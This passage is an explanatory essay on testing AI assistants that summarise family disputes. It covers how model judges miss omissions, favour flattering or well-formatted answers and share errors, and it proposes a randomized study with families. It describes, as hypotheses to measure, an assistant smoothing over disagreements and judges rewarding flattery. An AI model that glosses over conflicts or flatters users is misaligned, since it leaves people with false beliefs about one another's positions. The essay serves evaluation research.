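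Fox and colleagues measured how this affects judging. They took accurate medical notes and made copies with a single error: a missing fact, an altered fact or a false addition. A judge gets 1 if it always rates the faulty copy below the accurate one, and 0.5 if it guesses. Eight versions of a GPT judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking explicitly whether anything important was missing barely helped. A judge like this could easily pass an assistant that never mentioned the sale, even though it would catch one that invented a quarrel between the siblings.

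Replacing the open question with closed ones helped more. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. For the siblings, "Is anything missing?" becomes "Does the summary include Ana's wish to keep the house?" The better of two methods built this way flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones. Coverage is easier to judge because the list of disagreements already exists.

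Model judges also tend to approve of what they read. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty computer programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge with exactly those rates reads a set of summaries, half of them good. It will approve this share:

0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.855

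The developer would see a pass rate of 85.5% for an assistant that fails half the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, estimating the judge's two error rates from it and correcting the result. Here the correction is:

True share = (share approved − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75)

This gives back 0.5. But because the divisor is only 0.21, an error of two points in the approval rate becomes an error of almost ten points in the corrected rate. The correction is therefore unreliable when the judge hardly distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

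Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto an item raised this to 30.9%. One reason, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), is that judges from one model family tend to make the same mistakes. In its tests, stronger judges were less biased than weaker ones, but one of the strongest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed.

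### Whether judges are lenient towards polite vagueness

A judge that prefers a warm, vague summary to a plain, accurate one would reward an assistant for avoiding conflict at the expense of accuracy. No one appears to have tested whether judges have this preference when scoring summaries of disputes, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 12 biases in model judges. Some judges respond to emotional tone, and some favour answers that agree with or flatter the user. Either bias could raise the score of a summary that opens with "You all want what's best for your mother". Other judges prefer confident wording and specific detail, which would lower its score. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) had seven models rate job interview answers with the same content in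 two styles. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5, while answers hedged with phrases such as "I think" averaged 2.61. But the hedged answers still contained all the content, whereas a vague summary leaves some out, and judges are worst at noticing omissions.

A developer can measure a model judge's leniency by subtracting the average human score from the judge's average score, as *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) does in its study of how models rate search results. For disputes, the developer would do this once for polite, vague summaries and once for plain, complete ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives the vague summaries 4.2 where people give them 3.1, and the plain ones 4.0 where people give them 3.9. The judge overrates the vague summaries by 1.1 points and the plain ones by 0.1, which gives the vague summaries an unearned advantage of one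 point.

The judging setup also affects the scores. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that a judge with brief instructions scored the same answers more generously than one with a detailed scoring guide. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that formatting swayed judges more than any other bias he tested, and that they usually preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose. Both summaries should therefore have the same format. The judge should also see all the parties' positions at once, under neutral names, because Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that it may give in to anything that looks like a user's complaint.

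Developers should be more reluctant to have a model score recognition than any other measure. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between general-purpose model judges' ratings and people's own ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on thousands of human ratings for the same study reached only about 0.48. In a chat between three siblings, asking them directly is easier and more accurate than using a model.

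### A study with real families

Better judges wouldn't settle whether surfacing a disagreement leaves people better off. That takes a study with families who have a real decision to make, such as what to do with a parent's house. Researchers would interview every family member privately, then assign each family at random to one of four conditions:

- The family talks in a group chat without an assistant.
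- The family has an ordinary assistant with no special instructions about disagreement.
- The family has the same assistant with instructions to state every disagreement that someone has voiced, in neutral words.
- The family has no assistant but receives a plain list of those disagreements halfway through.

The ordinary assistant stands in for one that smooths over disagreements, because it would be wrong to instruct an assistant to mislead families. If the ordinary assistant states disagreements clearly, that result is also useful. The plain list shows how much of any upset comes from the content itself.

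The most important question, asked privately right after the conversation, is what each person thinks the others want. If Carla answers that Ana will accept a sale, the researchers can compare this with what Ana told them herself. Three siblings answering about the other two on four issues give 24 answers per family. An assistant that smooths over disagreements could produce the same agreement score as one that surfaces them, but the accuracy of these answers should differ.

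| What researchers would expect to see | Smoothing over | Surfacing | Inflaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people think they agree | Further than they do | About as far as they do | Less far than they do |
| Knowledge of one another's positions | No better than without an assistant | Better | Could go either way |
| Hostility in later messages | Low at first | Similar to the plain list | Higher than with the plain list |
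| Months later | Disagreements come as a surprise | Fewer surprises | Less willingness to talk |

The study could refute these predictions. If families whose disagreements the assistant stated knew one another's positions better but were on worse terms six months later, with no better settlements, that would be strong evidence for restraint.

The Maryland courts study, whose researchers later interviewed people by telephone and checked court records, is a model for the follow-up. On the day of the mediation, the researchers asked people whether the mediator had kept them from discussing important topics and whether all the underlying issues had come out. For the later interviews, they stopped trying to reach a person after five failed calls, and reached fewer than half. A family study should interview everyone separately, because Ben may think a settlement is working while Ana is looking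 for a flat. It should also report how many people it lost in each condition, since those who have fallen out may be the least likely to answer.

The study would have to be large, because a family can't have the same argument twice and so can take part in only one condition. By the standard formula, each condition would need about 63 families for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions. If the follow-up lost families at the rate Maryland lost participants, each condition would have to start with about 150. Work teams would be easier to study, because one team makes many decisions and can try several conditions. But employees may not speak freely if they think their manager could see the interviews.

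A cheaper first step is to have volunteers play the siblings, giving each a private position in writing. Volunteers have less at stake than a family, but researchers know the correct answer, and the volunteers can go quiet, unlike most simulated disputants.

Real families would need protection. The private interviews should ask about violence and threats. Anyone at risk should get help instead of a place in the study, and the others should be given an excuse that doesn't reveal the reason. Everyone should be able to leave without explaining why. The assistant should never receive the interviews, and a human mediator should be available to stop a conversation that turns threatening. Somebody also has to speak for a parent who can't take part.

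The hardest problem arises when the researchers discover that Carla is about to pay a deposit because she wrongly believes Ana has agreed. Leaving her with that belief would show the harm smoothing over does, but Carla would bear it. The researchers should record the mistake and, before the family signs or pays for anything, ask Ana whether they may correct it. If she refuses, they can still tell Carla to confirm everyone's consent before she pays. These warnings will make smoothing over look less harmful at the six-month interview than it would be in an ordinary family chat, where nobody has interviewed Ana.
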